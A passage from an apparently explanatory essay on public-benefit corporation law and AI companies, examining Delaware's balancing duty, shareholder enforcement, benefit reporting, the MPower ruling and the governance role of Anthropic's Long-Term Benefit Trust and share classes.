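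More usefully, the Maine Legislature's bill lets directors give priority to an interest in line with the company's charter. A founder could use this to put safety ahead of profit, which would partly fix *w* in advance. Delaware's statute has no such sentence. But its general rules let a charter include lawful provisions about how the board manages the business, so a Delaware founder could probably do something similar.

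### Entering and leaving the form

In 2013, a conventional corporation in Delaware needed the approval of 90 percent of its shares to become a PBC. Shareholders who had not voted for the change also had appraisal rights, so they could ask a court to determine the fair value of their shares and make the company pay it. In 2015, the state lowered the required vote to two-thirds and ended appraisal rights for publicly traded companies, as the law firm WSGR explains.

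The 2020 Act, which introduced today's ordinary-majority rule for becoming or ceasing to be a PBC, also ended appraisal rights for private companies that become PBCs. The same majority can now approve a merger that converts a PBC's shares into those of a conventional corporation. The Act passed the House 40 to 1 and the Senate 21 to 0, according to Plural Policy's *HB 341* (2020).

Easier entry has probably brought in companies that would otherwise have stayed conventional, but companies can now also drop the duty more easily. Before 2020, a founder who cared about the mission and held 35 percent of the votes could have stopped the company from dropping its public benefit, because the other shareholders needed two-thirds and had at most 65 percent. Now they can outvote her. The board has to propose the change first, but shareholders who hold a majority can usually elect directors who will.

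Delaware lets a charter require a larger vote than the statute does, so a company can restore the old protection. A founder who wants the company to keep its public benefit after she no longer controls it should therefore read the charter's voting clause at least as carefully as its statement of purpose.

### What a conventional board can already do

Joo thinks the benefit corporation is redundant because conventional directors already have so much freedom. One of his examples is *Kahn v. Sullivan* (1991). The board of Occidental Petroleum agreed to build a $50 million museum for the art collection of its chief executive, Armand Hammer, and pledged $35 million for its running costs. Shareholders sued, and Delaware's Supreme Court accepted that the business judgment rule covered the decision. It did not make the board prove that the museum would benefit the company, and was satisfied by annual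 reports that described the goodwill from supporting the collection. The case is not a complete test, because the courts were approving a settlement rather than ruling after a trial, but it suggests that a board can spend a great deal on something other than profit.

The Craigslist case, *eBay v. Newmark*, seems to show the opposite, because the judge criticized directors who put public service ahead of profit. Joo replies that the judge did not need those remarks to decide the case. The directors had adopted a takeover defense, which Delaware courts examine more strictly than ordinary business decisions, and the judge had already found that the two founders acted out of resentment at eBay's competing site. Strine, by contrast, treats the duty to shareholders as the case's holding, but he says directors breach that duty when they admit to treating some other interest as an end in itself.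 Joo observes that a duty not to admit to other goals is much less demanding than a duty to pursue profit.

If Joo is right, a conventional board could also delay the release in the example. It would record that an accident could ruin the company's reputation, and a court would very likely accept that reason. A PBC's board could record its actual reason, that waiting saves other people more than it costs the shareholders.

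Joo underestimates the value of letting directors give their real reason for caution. A board that must always present caution as profitable has a reason not to ask its staff how much the public stands to lose, because the answer could become evidence against it. Its policy is also easy to reverse, since a new chief executive only has to show that caution is unprofitable. But Joo is right that the law doesn't force either board to wait, so the public-benefit form helps directors who already want to protect the public but does little to persuade the rest.

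### The sale of Twitter

The public-benefit form could make more difference when someone wants to buy the company. In April 2022, Elon Musk offered to buy Twitter for $54.20 a share, or about $44 billion. The board adopted a poison pill to keep him from buying control on the open market, but less than two weeks later it agreed to sell.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Twitter's sale to Elon Musk to explain the PBC form in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). In Gadinis's view, even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public square, they had to sell because he had offered so much more than their advisers thought the company was worth. Directors of a PBC could have been required to consider more than the price.

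Gadinis slightly overstates the conventional duty. The *Revlon* rule applies only once the board has decided to sell the company for cash or otherwise give up control. Before that, Delaware's courts let a board refuse a bid if it reasonably thinks that the price is too low or that its own long-term plan is better. Twitter's directors could probably have refused Musk on such grounds, but they would have struggled to defend a refusal because their advisers had called the price fair. Distrust of Musk's plans for public debate would not have been enough, because Delaware's Supreme Court had said in a footnote in *Mills v. Macmillan* (1989) that boards could consider a bid's effect on other groups only if this had some reasonable relationship to shareholders' interests.

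Suppose a board has decided to sell and has two cash offers. One bidder offers $50 a share and plans to dismiss the staff who check the product for public harm. The other offers $48 and will keep them. If both offers are equally certain to go through, a conventional corporation's board must recommend the $50 offer, but a PBC's board may choose either. *From Algorithms to Altruism*, by the law firm Farrell Fritz, similarly suggests that a PBC's board can more easily defend turning down a hostile bid.

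In July 2022 Musk tried to withdraw from his agreement to buy Twitter, and Twitter's board sued to make him complete the purchase. A conventional board had little choice but to sue, because the agreed price was far above the market price. A PBC's board could have considered letting him withdraw if it believed he would damage public debate.

The statute protects the directors from a lawsuit over the choice, but shareholders still have to approve a merger. They could vote down the $48 offer or replace a board that refused $50.

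### Is balancing a good idea?

*A Theory of the Stakeholder Corporation* (Magill, Quinzii and Rochet, 2015) makes a formal case for asking managers to serve workers and consumers as well as shareholders. It models a large firm whose spending on prevention affects the probability of a bad outcome. Workers and consumers lose when one occurs, but shareholders do not count those losses, so the firm spends too little.

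Suppose $4 million of maintenance would cut the chance of a factory shutdown from 10 percent to 5 percent. A shutdown would cost the shareholders $60 million, the workers $20 million and the customers $40 million. On average, the maintenance would save the shareholders $3 million, which is less than it costs, and the three groups together $6 million. A manager who serves all three groups would therefore pay for it, but one who serves only the shareholders would not.

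Magill and colleagues propose that managers maximize the total welfare of these groups. To make this practical, they would create new property rights for employees and consumers, and have managers maximize the combined value of those rights and the shares. If the maintenance made a job at the factory more secure, the employees' rights would be worth more, and the manager could count that increase. In an economy with one firm, the result is Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. This no longer holds when there are several firms or when people differ from one another.

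The model supports a duty to workers and customers better than it supports a duty to the general public, because workers and customers deal with the firm in markets. Suppose the maintenance costs $8 million, and a shutdown would also do $200 million of damage to the neighbors. The maintenance would still save workers, customers and shareholders only $6 million, so the manager refuses to pay for it, although it would also save the neighbors $10 million. The neighbors hold no right in the firm with a price that would fall when the risk to them rises.

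In *Value Maximisation, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001), Michael Jensen objected to serving several goals at once. A manager told to maximize both profit and market share can do so for a while, because some changes increase both. Eventually, gaining market share reduces profit, and she has no rule for when to stop. Jensen thought such managers would serve their own interests, since nobody could show that they had failed. He wanted them to maximize the firm's long-run value, and to treat employees and customers well because that value depends on them.

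Jensen's objection applies to Delaware's statute because it doesn't set the weight, *w*, that directors must give to outsiders' losses. Once a company chooses a *w*, its directors again have a single goal, which is to maximize shareholders' gains minus *w* times outsiders' losses. A charter could require them to count each dollar an outsider loses as at least 50 cents. This would answer Jensen's point about logic but not his worry about accountability, because directors could still choose a convenient estimate of the risk.

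Like other defenders of shareholder control, Jensen thought the government should deal with externalities. Where it has not, a company's value can be a poor guide to the public interest, as in the release example, even though it is easier to measure.

Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita raised a more practical objection in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020). They argued that whatever the law allows, directors have little incentive to help other groups at shareholders' expense, because shareholders elect them and much of their pay is in stock. In the example, a director with 0.1 percent of the company gains $350,000 from the early release and nothing from protecting the public. Bebchuk and Tallarita also feared that boards would use concern for other groups as an excuse to escape shareholders' control, and that promises of better corporate behavior would weaken the demand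 for regulation.

One reply is that people do not always follow their financial incentives. A founder can choose directors who care about the public, and the statute protects them when they act on it. But later directors will need shareholders' votes, and a director who repeatedly gives up $350 million may not get them. Bebchuk and Tallarita were also writing mainly about companies whose shareholders choose the board. If a company instead gives that power to people who own no shares, and does not tie directors' pay to the share price, directors lose much of their incentive to choose a low *w*.

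## Who can enforce the public benefit and how it is measured

Unless somebody can sue directors for ignoring the public, the balancing duty depends on their consciences. The Delaware Code rules out most people who would have a reason to sue. Under section 365, the directors of a public-benefit corporation (PBC) owe outsiders no duty, so neither a neighbor harmed by the company's decisions nor a charity that works for the cause named in the charter can sue them for ignoring their interests. Section 367 reserves the claim for shareholders who own enough stock.

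### Two million dollars of stock

The plaintiffs must together own at least 2 percent of the company's shares on the day they sue. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need only 2 percent or $2 million of stock, whichever is less, so $2 million is enough at any listed company worth more than $100 million.

Anthropic (2026) priced its first public offering at $83 a share in November, for trading on Nasdaq. At that price, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, valued the company at $1.5 trillion, so 2 percent would cost $30 billion. A shareholder can therefore meet the dollar limit by owning about one share in every 750,000.

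At an unlisted PBC, the 2 percent ownership requirement for suing has no dollar cap. Just before the listing, anyone who wanted to sue Anthropic's directors over how they balanced competing interests would have needed about $30 billion of stock at the offer price. Very few investors could own that much, and those who did would have a great deal to gain from the company's profits. The requirement is easier to meet at a small company, since 2 percent of a $5 million business is $100,000.

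Going public made Anthropic's board easier to sue. A pension fund or a charity could buy $2 million of stock, and 24,100 people could together hold the same amount by buying one share each. But they would have to buy before the decision they object to, because a derivative suit still requires the plaintiff to have held stock at the time of the wrong. Someone who first bought in the November offering cannot bring a derivative suit over an October board decision.

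She would also have little money at stake. If the company in the release example is worth $1.5 trillion, a shareholder with $2 million of stock makes about $470 from the $350 million the company gains by releasing early. A public-spirited shareholder could easily give that up, but her lawyers would cost far more, and the outsiders she was protecting have no practical way to share the bill. A shareholder who thinks the board cares too much about outsiders can just as well sue under Section 367.

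If a suit succeeded, a judge could probably stop the board from going ahead or make it decide again with better information. Variant's *AI Governance*, an essay by an investment fund, calls this kind of court order the only remedy. Section 367 contains no such limit, but damages are unlikely because directors with no conflict of interest are usually protected from personal liability. Any damages in a derivative suit would go to the company, not to the people it had harmed.

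### The MPower case

In July 2026, when Delaware's PBC statute was thirteen years old, a court ruled for the first time on what it requires of directors. In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook (2026) dismissed a suit against three directors of MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students who want to study in the United States.

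According to the complaint, MPower was running short of the $17 million in cash that its loan terms required it to have by the end of January 2025. Two investment funds, which already held almost $109 million of its debt and a quarter of its stock, offered a new loan. In return, their old debt would turn into shares at $2.25 each, giving them nearly 85 percent of the company. Investors had paid $15.50 a share in 2021. The board left the decision to three directors with no personal interest in the deal, who hired their own lawyers and financial adviser and looked for other offers. Shareholders with more than half of the stock asked for a vote, but the three directors approved the deal without one.

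Holders of nearly 30 percent of the stock sued, mainly because they thought the directors should have searched harder for a better offer. Cook decided that a PBC's directors have no *Revlon* duty to seek the best price when selling control, because the statute requires them to balance the price against other interests. He left open whether a court should still examine a sale of control more strictly than an ordinary business decision.

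The shareholders lost because section 365 protects a decision that is informed and disinterested, unless every person of sound judgment would reject it. They conceded that the three directors had no conflict of interest. Their complaint about the search for offers concerned only the shareholders' money, but Cook held that they needed facts about how the directors had informed themselves on the three interests a PBC must balance. He equated the test of sound judgment with the rule against waste, which a board breaks only if the company gets essentially nothing for what it gives, and MPower had received its loan.

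This makes the test of sound judgment very easy to pass. A board that accepts $950 million of expected harm to outsiders to gain $350 million has not wasted the company's assets in this sense.

Late in the case, the shareholders argued that the directors had not balanced anything, since no record showed that they had. Cook replied that the shareholders should have made this claim in their complaint and supported it with facts. They had a right to inspect the company's books and records for such facts but had not tried to use it. The court therefore never found out whether the directors had considered the students.

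A better-prepared plaintiff would first get the minutes of the board's meetings. She has some basis for a case if they contain no discussion of outsiders, but probably has no case if they record an hour's presentation on the risks.

As of late 2026, no court appears to have found that a PBC's board failed to balance. The law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that are listed or plan to be soon. By June, shareholders had sued only four of the listed ones, according to Variant, and none of those suits was about balancing. Elon Musk's suit over OpenAI's mission might have offered guidance, but a federal jury ruled against him in May (Fortune, 2026), finding that he had sued too late (Variant). The shortage of cases could mean that boards balance well, but it could just as easily mean that potential plaintiffs don't sue because they are unlikely to win.

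Courts may also be too slow. The MPower shareholders sued in August 2025 and asked for a fast hearing. The court refused and did not issue its decision in the case until almost a year after they sued. At that pace, a board deciding whether to delay a model by three months could release it long before a court ruled.

### Reports that the board writes about itself

Section 366 of the Delaware Code requires a PBC to give its shareholders a benefit report at least every two years, covering both the named benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. The board sets the objectives, chooses the standards for measuring progress, provides facts based on those standards and assesses its own success. The charter or bylaws may require more frequent reports, publication of the reports or third-party certification, but the statute does not.

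An AI company could therefore report how many hospitals use its model and leave out how often the model gave dangerous advice. The hospital count would have to be accurate, but the company could choose that measure without outside approval.

Variant describes the report as private. That is fair for a company with a few dozen investors, but anyone who buys a share in a listed company should be able to see its report. A journalist could have obtained Anthropic's by buying a share for $83.

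Some other states require more. *N.Y. Business Corporation Law Section 1708* requires an annual report and makes the company post it on its website. The Arizona Legislature's *Preparation of annual benefit report* requires a company to explain how it chose its outside standard and to describe anything that hindered it in producing the benefit. Vermont law has shareholders approve or reject the report by majority vote. Such a vote would add little at Anthropic, where the co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters.

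Variant cites two publications from 2018, by Caleb Diehl and Ellen Berrey, as evidence that companies reported inconsistently and frequently ignored the requirement to publish benefit reports. Both appeared before any leading AI company had become a PBC, so they may be a poor guide to how a large listed company with a staff of securities lawyers would report. But according to Variant, xAI gave up its PBC status in 2024 without ever publishing a benefit report. Riso (2025), in *Sustainable but Not Accountable*, notes that earlier studies found benefit corporations' reporting ambiguous and inconsistent, and proposes a method for assessing it.

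Section 366 sets no penalty for a missing report, but the holder of a single share could probably ask a court to order the company to produce the report, because the ownership threshold in section 367 applies only to claims about balancing. This may be the easiest claim to win under the PBC statute.

### What would count as failure

Anthropic's charter calls for the "responsible development" of advanced AI to serve "the long-term benefit of humanity". The board can report a success if the company releases a model early and the model helps researchers find a new drug, or report responsible development if the company waits. If criminals use the model to attack a hospital, the board can answer that a less careful competitor's model would have done more damage, which may be true.

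It is hard to think of a result that the board would have to call a failure, other than a catastrophe that the company plainly caused. The long term extends decades beyond any two-year report. Because the benefit is to humanity, the board can weigh gains to patients against losses to other people however it thinks fair. It also has to compare the result with what would have happened without Anthropic, which nobody can observe.

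Other PBCs have chosen equally vague benefits. Variant's examples include the software company Veeva, which promises to make the industries it serves "more productive", and Vital Farms, which lists "bringing joy to our customers" among its public benefits.

The word "responsible" is easier to apply because it concerns the company's conduct, which people can check sooner than humanity's long-term welfare. Variant suggests that a charter could allow the release of an advanced model only after a named safety evaluation. A company that skipped the evaluation would clearly have failed to meet that requirement, and a judge could find this without assessing humanity's long-term welfare.

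AI changes quickly, so a test named in the charter in 2026 may be useless by 2028, and a company could pass it while ignoring a danger that nobody had thought of when the test was chosen. A charter might do better to require the board to announce its tests before the company trains each model, and to publish the results even if they are embarrassing.

Some promises are easy to measure but reveal little about safety. ABC News reports that Anthropic has pledged at least 5 percent of its stock to a public-benefit fund, which would be worth about $75 billion at the offer price. Anyone could check whether the fund received the shares. But the company could keep this promise and still release a model it should have held back.

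### The charge of ethics-washing

In *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End*, Marquis (2025), a professor of management at Cambridge, calls AI companies' use of PBCs "a wildly successful form of ethics-washing". He argues that the PBC form makes companies look accountable to regulators and the public, which helps them avoid closer oversight. One of his examples is xAI, which built a polluting supercomputer near a mostly Black neighborhood in Memphis and released a chatbot that praised Hitler.

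In July 2025, Marquis described xAI as a PBC, although by Variant's account it had dropped that status more than a year earlier. His mistake supports part of his argument. If a professor who writes about corporate accountability did not notice the change, a company may keep much of a PBC's good reputation after giving up the duty.

But Marquis gives no case in which a legislator or regulator held back because a company was a PBC, so these examples do not show that the form helps companies escape oversight.

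A company's public statements are also poor evidence of its motives when it gives up nothing by making them. In June 2026, Anthropic said the world should build a way to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI. Variant points out that a coordinated slowdown would also have kept Anthropic's competitors behind it. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly.

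Defenders of the public-benefit corporation usually argue that it protects directors who already want to serve the public. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, conclude from the MPower ruling that an informed and disinterested board with a rational purpose should have significant protection. They are not neutral observers, because they are partners at Wilson Sonsini, one of the law firms named on Anthropic's registration statement. But the ruling supports their conclusion, since MPower's directors defeated the holders of nearly 30 percent of the stock without a trial.

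A board could expect similar protection whether it delayed the release in the example or went ahead with it. MPower's directors needed that protection because they had handed control to two lenders, and they never had to show that the deal was good for students.

### Proposals to change the statute

Marquis complains that the people AI companies harm have no practical recourse. A legislature could respond by letting anyone materially affected sue over how directors balance competing interests. This would achieve little by itself, because the protection that defeated MPower's shareholders would also apply to the new plaintiffs' suits. Some people might also sue to stop a release while patients sue to speed it up. The judge would have no basis for choosing between them, because the statute does not specify how much weight directors must give to outsiders' losses.

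A narrower right would be more useful. It could let someone who faced serious harm ask a court only whether the board had investigated that harm before deciding. Judges already consider similar questions about whether directors informed themselves, and a board that expected the question would have a reason to investigate.

A state attorney general could sue on the public's behalf without buying stock. Variant describes a precedent from 2002, when the charitable trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey tried to sell the company and Pennsylvania's attorney general sued to block the sale. The attorney general's authority came from the state's supervision of charities, which is also why attorneys general have a say over OpenAI. An ordinary PBC is not a charity, so the legislature would have to extend that authority to PBCs.

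Attorneys general have limited staff and may choose cases for political reasons. They would also have trouble proving that a company had failed to benefit humanity. But with the power to demand a board's minutes, they could at least learn whether the directors had done any balancing, which the MPower plaintiffs never tried to find out.

Marquis wants PBCs to write measurable goals with deadlines into their governing documents, tie bonuses to them, publish detailed annual reports and submit to independent audits. An audit could include an outside estimate of risk, which would make it harder for the board to choose a convenient one. In the release example, halving the risk estimate changed the board's decision from waiting to releasing. But an auditor could not decide how much outsiders' losses should count, and an auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to agree with the board.

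Delaware already lets companies adopt outside standards voluntarily, but they may not want to bind themselves. Variant cites a 2024 study in which Jens Dammann examined all nineteen PBCs then trading on American markets. Only four required a supermajority vote to weaken their stated benefit, although thirteen of the other fifteen required one to change other parts of their charters.

A legislature could also require every large AI developer to become a PBC. This would cover Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, and their directors could no longer say that the law made them put shareholders first. But under Delaware's current rules, Meta's board could still give the public almost no weight, and Mark Zuckerberg would still control the shareholders' vote. Investors and staff would also lose whatever they can now learn from a company's choice to become a PBC.

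A state that imposed a strict version of the requirement on its own corporations might lose them to other states. When the advertising company The Trade Desk wanted to reincorporate from Delaware to Nevada, a Delaware court allowed the move by a simple majority vote because the two-thirds rule in the company's charter did not cover it. To keep corporations from escaping the requirement by moving, Congress would have to impose it, or a state would have to apply it to companies incorporated elsewhere, contrary to the usual rule that a company's home state governs its internal affairs.

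The Grunin Center found that no state revised its existing social-enterprise laws in 2024. Its *2025 2026 Grunin Tepper Report* (2026) describes a five-year slowdown in legislation and leaves open whether legislators have lost interest or most of the demand has been met. For now, founders who want stronger protection for the public have to write it into the charter themselves.

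## A trust that elects the board: Anthropic

Anthropic's founders wrote much more than a public benefit into their charter. In 2023 Anthropic conceded that the public-benefit corporation (PBC) form lets directors weigh the public's interests but does not make them "directly accountable to other stakeholders". Only shareholders can elect, remove or sue the directors.

Anthropic created a new kind of shareholder, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), rather than trying to give the public any of these rights. The Trust has votes, almost no claim on profits and a duty to consider the public.

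### The design of 2023

In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for particular people. If a woman leaves a house in trust for her grandchildren and the trustee sells it cheaply to a friend, the grandchildren can sue. Anthropic's Trust is a purpose trust, which has a goal and no beneficiaries. The trustees must use their powers so that the company carries out its balancing duty responsibly.

Because a purpose trust has no beneficiaries, someone else must be able to hold the trustees to its purpose. Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust agreement gives this right to the company and to groups of shareholders who have owned enough stock for long enough. Most of those who can sue the trustees for neglecting the public might therefore profit from that neglect. The three lawyers helped design the Trust as Anthropic's outside counsel, so they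 know its terms well but have an interest in its reputation.

The Trust has five seats, and no trustee may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The company's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search, and the trustees have chosen their own successors since then. Each serves a one-year term, so that the others regularly reconsider whether to keep her. They must consult the company's directors and chief executive before they appoint anyone. They can ask the company for any information reasonably appropriate to their task, but it may withhold some, such as customers' confidential data.

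The trustees' power comes from a special class of shares, Class T. At first these shares let them elect one of Anthropic's five directors. The number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money, and Anthropic promised the Trust a majority within four years. Anthropic phased in this power because it wanted time to correct mistakes in the design. It also thought that a young company works best with few people to answer to, and that outsiders need more protection as the company's effects on society grow.

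The charter also requires Anthropic to notify the Trust before it takes certain major steps. By October 2026 these included handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the shares, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a reading of the charter by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the Trust can block important decisions. But the provisions loops describes only entitle the Trust to notice, so it would have to block a decision through the directors it elects.

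Morley and his co-authors list three ways to change the Trust's powers. The trustees and the shareholders can agree on a change. Until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, the trustees and the company's directors could also agree on one. A large enough majority of shareholders can also make a change without the trustees' consent, and the required majority grows over time. Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe", because few people get such an unusual arrangement right on the first try.

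Ben & Jerry's shows why investors might want a failsafe. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it agreed that an independent board would look after the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Seven American states then sold pension-fund holdings in Unilever worth almost $1 billion, and Unilever's share price fell by more than a fifth in six months, though some of that fall probably had other causes. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told Fortune that the independent directors could do whatever they wanted, "and they couldn't easily be removed."

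A failsafe answers Fried's objection by bringing back some of the problem the Trust was meant to solve. Trustees who know that shareholders can take away their powers have a reason to avoid decisions that would anger them enough to do it.

### Who holds which votes

Anthropic (2026) closed its first public offering on November 20, after selling 1.127 billion shares, about 6 percent of the company. The buyers received Class A stock, one of five classes described in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an updated version of its prospectus.

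| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Full |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Same as Class A |
| T | The Trust, which holds a single share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which holds a single share | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
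| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on "certain limited matters" | None |

The founders' 50.1 percent applies to the general vote, which decides ordinary shareholder resolutions and elects three of the seven directors, as *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains. The Trust elects the other four. Its directors must make up a majority of the authorized seats, so the founders cannot outnumber them simply by enlarging the board.

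The founders' share is new. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported the plan before the company filed its prospectus, describing it as protection against pressure from outside shareholders. Anthropic can issue any amount of new Class A stock without reducing the founders' 50.1 percent. Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), so together they cast at least 55 percent of the general vote. A founder could give away 98 percent of their stock and still help decide how the Class F share is voted.

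Outside investors lost more in this change than the Trust did. Before the offering, preferred stockholders elected a director, Yasmin Razavi. Now the founders can fill all three seats that the Trust does not fill. Amazon owns 14.6 percent of the company and Google owns 13.4 percent, but their Class N shares carry no general voting rights.

This can help the public because investors can no longer vote out the founders' directors for giving up $350 million to delay a dangerous release. But if the founders come to prefer the money, ordinary shareholders who care about the public cannot outvote them.

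### Electing a director

The trustees fill each of the Trust's four seats by choosing a candidate and electing her with the Class T share. No other shareholder votes on these seats, but one of them requires an additional approval. If anyone close to management controls that approval, the Trust can freely choose only three of the seven directors, one short of a majority.

The founders choose the other three directors. They decide among themselves how to vote the Class F share, and their candidate wins even if every outside shareholder votes against her.

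If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if 60 percent of the Class A votes go to one candidate and 40 percent to another, the Class F votes also divide 60 to 40, and the first candidate wins. A deadlock among the founders would therefore give ordinary shareholders control of the three seats. Seven founders cannot tie on a yes-or-no question unless someone abstains, but six could.

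### Replacing the chief executive

The trustees cannot dismiss Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; only the board can replace him. Under the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

Suppose Amodei wants to immediately release the model in the release example, and the trustees consider this reckless enough to dismiss him. They would first try to persuade their four directors. If one refused, the trustees could remove her and elect someone who agreed with them. The board could then dismiss Amodei by four votes to three, even if every director the founders had chosen voted against it.

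Amodei could stay on the board, because the founders control his seat. If he did, the new chief executive would report to a board that included her predecessor and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. She would also manage a staff that might want him back.

This plan requires a full board. Jay Kreps, a director chosen by the Trust, resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. He would have an obvious conflict in a vote on his own job, but probably not in a vote on releasing a model. So for at least four months, the Trust's directors could not have stopped a release if the other three had all supported it.

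### Abolishing or weakening the Trust

In the charter that Anthropic used just before the offering, loops found no clause that let other shareholders override the Trust. Those shareholders could convert the Class T share into ordinary stock only if the Trust and large majorities of several other classes agreed. loops concluded that the failsafe must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. An earlier charter did set the size of the vote needed to change the Trust's powers, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post by someone who had obtained that charter from the state of Delaware. Anthropic therefore seems to have moved or rewritten the rule.

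Delaware law normally lets the holders of a class of stock vote separately on a charter amendment that would harm their rights. The trustees could use this vote to protect Class T, unless they had already agreed to a different procedure. The wording of the trust agreement may therefore matter more than anything in the charter.

Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in September that a special class of employee stock would break ties on some corporate issues. The IPO prospectus gives Class E stock a vote only on "certain limited matters", which Popular AI describes as specified protections. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them.

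So neither the founders, with their 50.1 percent, nor the employees can overrule the Trust alone. Their joint power most plausibly covers changes to the Trust's rights, since employees vote only on listed matters. None of these accounts describes a direct vote by founders and employees on one of the Trust's directors or on a board decision to delay a model.

But they could probably reverse such a decision indirectly. If the Trust's directors insisted on three months of safety work, the founders and employees could take away the Trust's board seats and elect a board that would release the model. Organizing the vote might take much of the three months, but the threat of a vote could work faster, especially on trustees who would concede one decision to keep their power.

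The override gives the final decision to people with a lot of money at stake. Each founder owns about 1.3 percent of Anthropic. If Anthropic were the company in the release example, each founder would gain about $4.6 million from the early release. Employees with stock would also gain, while the trustees would gain nothing.

Still, founders and employees may be better holders of this power than outside investors. They know more about the models, and many of them joined Anthropic because they were worried about AI. If the trustees ever chose reckless directors, the staff might be the first to notice. The rules allow founders and employees to use the override to stop a reckless board or to remove a cautious one, so whether it helps or harms the public depends on how they would use it.

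### What happens when the founders leave

The Class F share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in their joint company. Five would have to leave before that could happen, so the founders could keep control of the general vote for decades.

After that, the holders of Class A stock will elect the three general directors. The board will also divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Companies once commonly adopted staggered terms to slow hostile takeovers, because a buyer could not replace the whole board in one election. Most large American companies have since moved to annual elections, which make directors more responsive to shareholders.

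The Class T share does not expire. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, which is reasonable because the Trust chooses most of the board and would no longer face a controlling group. The Trust may therefore matter most after all its present members have left.

Anthropic has also planned for someone outside the Trust obtaining the Class T share. Directors would still have to follow the provisions about the company's public benefit. That requirement would protect the public only weakly, because the balancing duty is so hard to enforce.

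### The trustees and their record

Neil Buddy Shah, the chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the only one of the first five trustees still serving. The others were Jason Matheny, Kanika Bahl, Paul Christiano and Zach Robinson. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined, but Lichtenberg's list of trustees from late October does not include him. The rules did not require anyone to leave, because trustees can renew their annual terms without limit.

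Shah's fellow trustees in October were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security; and Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. The fifth seat was vacant.

Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. None of the four trustees in October had made a career in that field, although Anthropic's prospectus lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the Trust should have. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body."

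His criticism is serious, because Anthropic created the Trust mainly for extreme events. Trustees who cannot judge a technical argument about a model's dangers will have to rely on the company's staff or hire their own advisers. But the trustees' main job is to choose directors, and Bernanke has dealt with a rare disaster in which private companies' mistakes cost the public a great deal. A Trust with one alignment researcher and one former central banker would probably be better than one with two of either.

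The trustees' best-documented use of their power is appointing directors. By October 2026 the directors they had appointed were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis; and apparently Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Anthropic's announcement did not say who had chosen Liddell, but loops worked it out by elimination. Hastings is the board's lead independent director, and the other two make up its safety and risk committee.

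The trustees have been slow to fill the board seats they control. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical post from 2024, quotes a schedule under which the Trust could elect two of five directors from July of that year and three from November. Kreps joined in May 2024, Hastings in May 2025, and a third outside director only in 2026. The seat Kreps left then stayed empty for months while the company prepared to sell shares to the public.

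Finding a good director takes time, and a bad director could do more damage than a vacancy. But the trustees' control of the board depends on filling every seat. They could prepare for resignations by agreeing on possible replacements in advance, as many boards do for a chief executive.

Nobody has publicly reported a case in which the Trust removed a director or made Anthropic delay a release. Trustees may have influenced decisions in private, since Anthropic's safety policy has called for the company to consult them about changes to the policy and to send them reports on a model's risks before releasing it. Their advice could be valuable, but outsiders cannot tell whether the company follows it when doing so is expensive.

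The public can read one statement from the trustees each year. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary by the Trust, after the company's assessment of its own progress toward five goals. Anthropic posts the report online and plans to publish one every year, which is more than Delaware requires.

### Secrecy, self-selection and founder control

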